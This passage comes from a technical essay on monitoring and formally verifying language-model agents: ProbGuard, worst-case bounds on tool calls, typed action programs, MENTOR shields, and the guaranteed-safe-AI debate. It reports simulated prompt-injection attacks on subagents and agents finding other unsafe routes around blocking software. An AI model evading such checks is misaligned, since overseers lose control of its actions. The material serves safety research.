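For larger tasks, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) replaces the full state with a short list of yes-or-no facts. For a household agent, these might include whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Experts choose the facts and decide which combinations are unsafe. The software then counts how often one combination follows another in recorded runs. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, which gives an estimated probability of 0.168.

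While the agent works, ProbGuard computes the probability that it will stay safe and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold. Prompting the household agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but it completed fewer tasks than with prompting. In driving simulations, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms.

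This is useful as an alarm, but the probabilities are not bounds on the agent's risk. Wang, Wei and colleagues analyse how many samples the estimates need under standard assumptions, including that the listed facts determine what is likely to happen next. If the agent must not leave a lit stove for more than 10 minutes, for example, the facts must include how long it has been away. A language model also reacts to the rest of the conversation, so two situations with identical facts can carry very different risks.

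### The model as a nondeterministic choice

Part of the backward calculation applies to language-model agents without any analysis of the network. We treat the software around the model as the program, and the model's output as a nondeterministic choice among the operations the software permits. Taking the largest expected harm at each choice then gives an upper bound that holds for any model, just as the earlier bounds held for all policies.

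Suppose the software allows at most 20 tool calls, and each call damages data with probability at most 0.001, whatever came before. With n for the number of calls left, the program is:

```
n := 20;  damage := 0;
while n > 0 and damage = 0 {
    if  true → { n := n − 1;  make any permitted tool call }
     □  true → { n := 0 }                                    (stop)
}
```

As I we can use 1 after damage and 1 − 0.999ⁿ before it. One pass through the loop gives:

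```
tool call:   at most  0.001 + 0.999 × (1 − 0.999^(n−1))  =  1 − 0.999^n
stop:        0
```

Neither value exceeds I, so I is a superinvariant for every sequence of choices, and the probability of damage is at most 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 0.0198. This bound holds even if the model's choices depend on the full history, are random or are the ones most likely to cause damage. It also holds if the owner replaces the model with another halfway through, or if the calls are not independent.

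The limit on calls matters because the bound rises with each call. But the bound now depends mostly on the condition "whatever came before", which requires the limit of 0.001 to hold for the most dangerous permitted call, with the most dangerous arguments, in the worst situation the agent could bring about. If the software permits a command that is certain to erase a database, the bound is 1, however rarely the model would use it.

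Past behaviour can't establish such a limit. Suppose 1% of calls time out, and half of those have already made the payment, so repeating them duplicates it. An agent that repeats one in five timed-out calls causes damage at a rate of about 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001 per call, and the bound of 0.0198 is correct for this agent. If a new model repeats every timed-out call, the probability of damage within 20 calls rises to about 0.091. A call right after a timeout now has a risk of up to 0.5, even though the tools are the same.

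*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes this fault in real systems. Most agent software treats a call as having either succeeded or failed, but after a timeout it may be unclear what happened on the server. The paper proposes a wrapper that checks the actual effect of a call before allowing a retry. If the check is reliable, it removes the dependence on earlier timeouts and makes the limit of 0.001 easier to defend.

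The program must also include every way the agent can affect the world. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) likewise leaves out the model's internals, and its central assumption is that the software can intercept every tool call before it takes effect. It records the effects of scripts separately because one permitted call can start a script that changes a thousand files. A limit of 20 calls therefore means little if the risk figure leaves out the effects of those scripts.

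### Rules that hold for every output

Many rules on tool use need no probabilities, because they forbid some operations outright. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) has the agent write its actions as programs in Haskell, a language whose type system can restrict what a program does. In one example, a bibliography may contain only entries from the publication database DBLP. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only values of type "Trusted", which the agent can obtain only by fetching them from DBLP. A program that tries to add an invented entry fails the type check and never runs. This holds for every program the model could write, although the agent can still cite the wrong paper.

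Zhou and colleagues also tested rules on the flow of information, using tasks in which outside text contains malicious instructions. The four models they tested resisted all the standard attacks without help, so the researchers simulated successful attacks by replacing the prompts of affected subagents with the attacker's text. All 735 attacks on each model failed with the rules in force, while between 114 and 310 succeeded without them. The rules also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack, from 67–76% to 40–48%.

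Company procedures are harder to formalize because they depend on the order of events. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a business travel manual as its example. The agent must check the distance before it books anything, may not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only when the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left. MENTOR translates the rules on order into temporal logic and the rules on arguments into formulas for Z3.

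The temporal rules define a finite game in which the agent picks tool calls and the environment determines their results. Before the agent starts work, the software marks each call that would make a violation unavoidable. It allows all other calls, much like the permissive guards in the original synthesis method. It also marks calls that make progress, and prevents the agent from finishing while a required booking is missing, up to a preset number of calls. When it blocks a call, it suggests one that complies.

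Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as passed only if all five runs succeeded. These results come from four of their settings:

| Agent | Task area | Without MENTOR | With MENTOR's text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | airline | 34% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | retail | 23% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 | banking | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 | healthcare | 87% | 92% |

The retail result is within the margin of error, but the overall improvement is large. It still falls short of a guarantee, partly because the proof applies to the real task only if the outputs of two language models are correct. One translates the manual, and the other converts the task and the tools' replies into labels. Additional models test the translation on example runs, but Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on these examples doesn't prove that every rule is right. If the labeling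 model labels a 400 km trip as longer than 500 km, the shield permits a forbidden flight.

Translation is a weak point in the wider literature too. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of agent safety in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In another finding, which the review calls a "verifier tax", software in one study blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers rated the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very low in certainty, so these figures may not hold elsewhere. MENTOR's suggestions address the related problem of agents repeating a blocked call.

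### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents the most ambitious version of this approach. It proposes that powerful AI systems should act only through a combination of a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system's outputs meet the specification in that model. For the robot, these would be the MDP, the cap on [f = 1], and a tool such as Caesar.

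Critics mostly attack the model and the specification. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that we have no complete symbolic description of physics, biology or people. In one of his examples, engineers verified properties of the Perseverance rover's landing software, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely on Mars. By one estimate, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions.

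Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He considers the weights of even a small language model far too large to verify. He thinks using a world model instead only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the world model matches reality.

The two sides disagree less about verifying the weights than this suggests. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, agrees that verifying large transformers directly is probably impractical. He wants a "gatekeeper" that lets an output take effect only after checking a proof about it, whatever the network computed. This treats the network as a nondeterministic choice, but it does not settle the dispute about the world model.

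Nora Ammann, another co-author, answers the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For instance, it can specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, without giving the exact value. The intervals for the robot's slow step likewise gave a range instead of an exact value. Martinez Suñe adds that the specification can limit the probability of harm, so the programme does not need to prove a failure rate of zero, contrary to Dickson's assumption.

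Hatfield-Dodds replied that it is "risible" to claim such models could be both correct and informative enough to be useful. In the tool-call example, if the best defensible limit per call were 0.1 instead of 0.001, the bound for 20 calls would be 0.878, which is valid but almost useless. How tight a defensible limit can be depends on the domain, so neither side can settle the question by general argument.

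DNA synthesis is a good test of the specification problem. Dickson argues that proving a sequence harmless would require simulating a human body for years. Omohundro responds that the machine only has to refuse sequences missing from an approved list, which is much easier to verify, although a biosafety board must still decide what belongs on the list. Ammann suggests checking whether any protein of a virus could help it enter human cells. This would also block some useful gene therapies, a loss she accepts. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits, which he doubts better engineering can overcome. One of his arguments is that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. But verifiers have handled many particular neural networks despite the same kind of worst-case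 hardness.

Ammann recommends the programme for areas with well-understood science, such as power grids and supply chains, but considers it unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates use closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but the dangers of general AI to argue that it is necessary. This is a fair criticism of the programme as a whole, though it matters less for agents that act only through a few well-defined tools.

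Proofs have become much easier to produce since that exchange. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. ARIA (2025), the British research agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, had already dropped the programme's machine-learning track because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the necessary capabilities. Easier proofs strengthen the verifier and can secure the software around an agent, but they don't define damage or give the probability that a tool call will cause it.

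AI could also help to build the world models. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes a loop in which a language model uses observations of an unfamiliar environment to write a PRISM program describing it. A model checker such as Storm tests the program against the specification, and the language model revises it using any counterexamples and new observations. For example, Storm can show that a warehouse is unsafe as described, but it can't detect that the description leaves out the forklifts. Delgrange therefore wants every learned model to include an estimate of its error. If an agent finds a shortcut it has rarely used, the verifier should mark the route as uncertified even when the model predicts it is safe. This is still a research agenda, and existing error estimates often assume that the agent has explored every state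 or that its data will not change as it learns.
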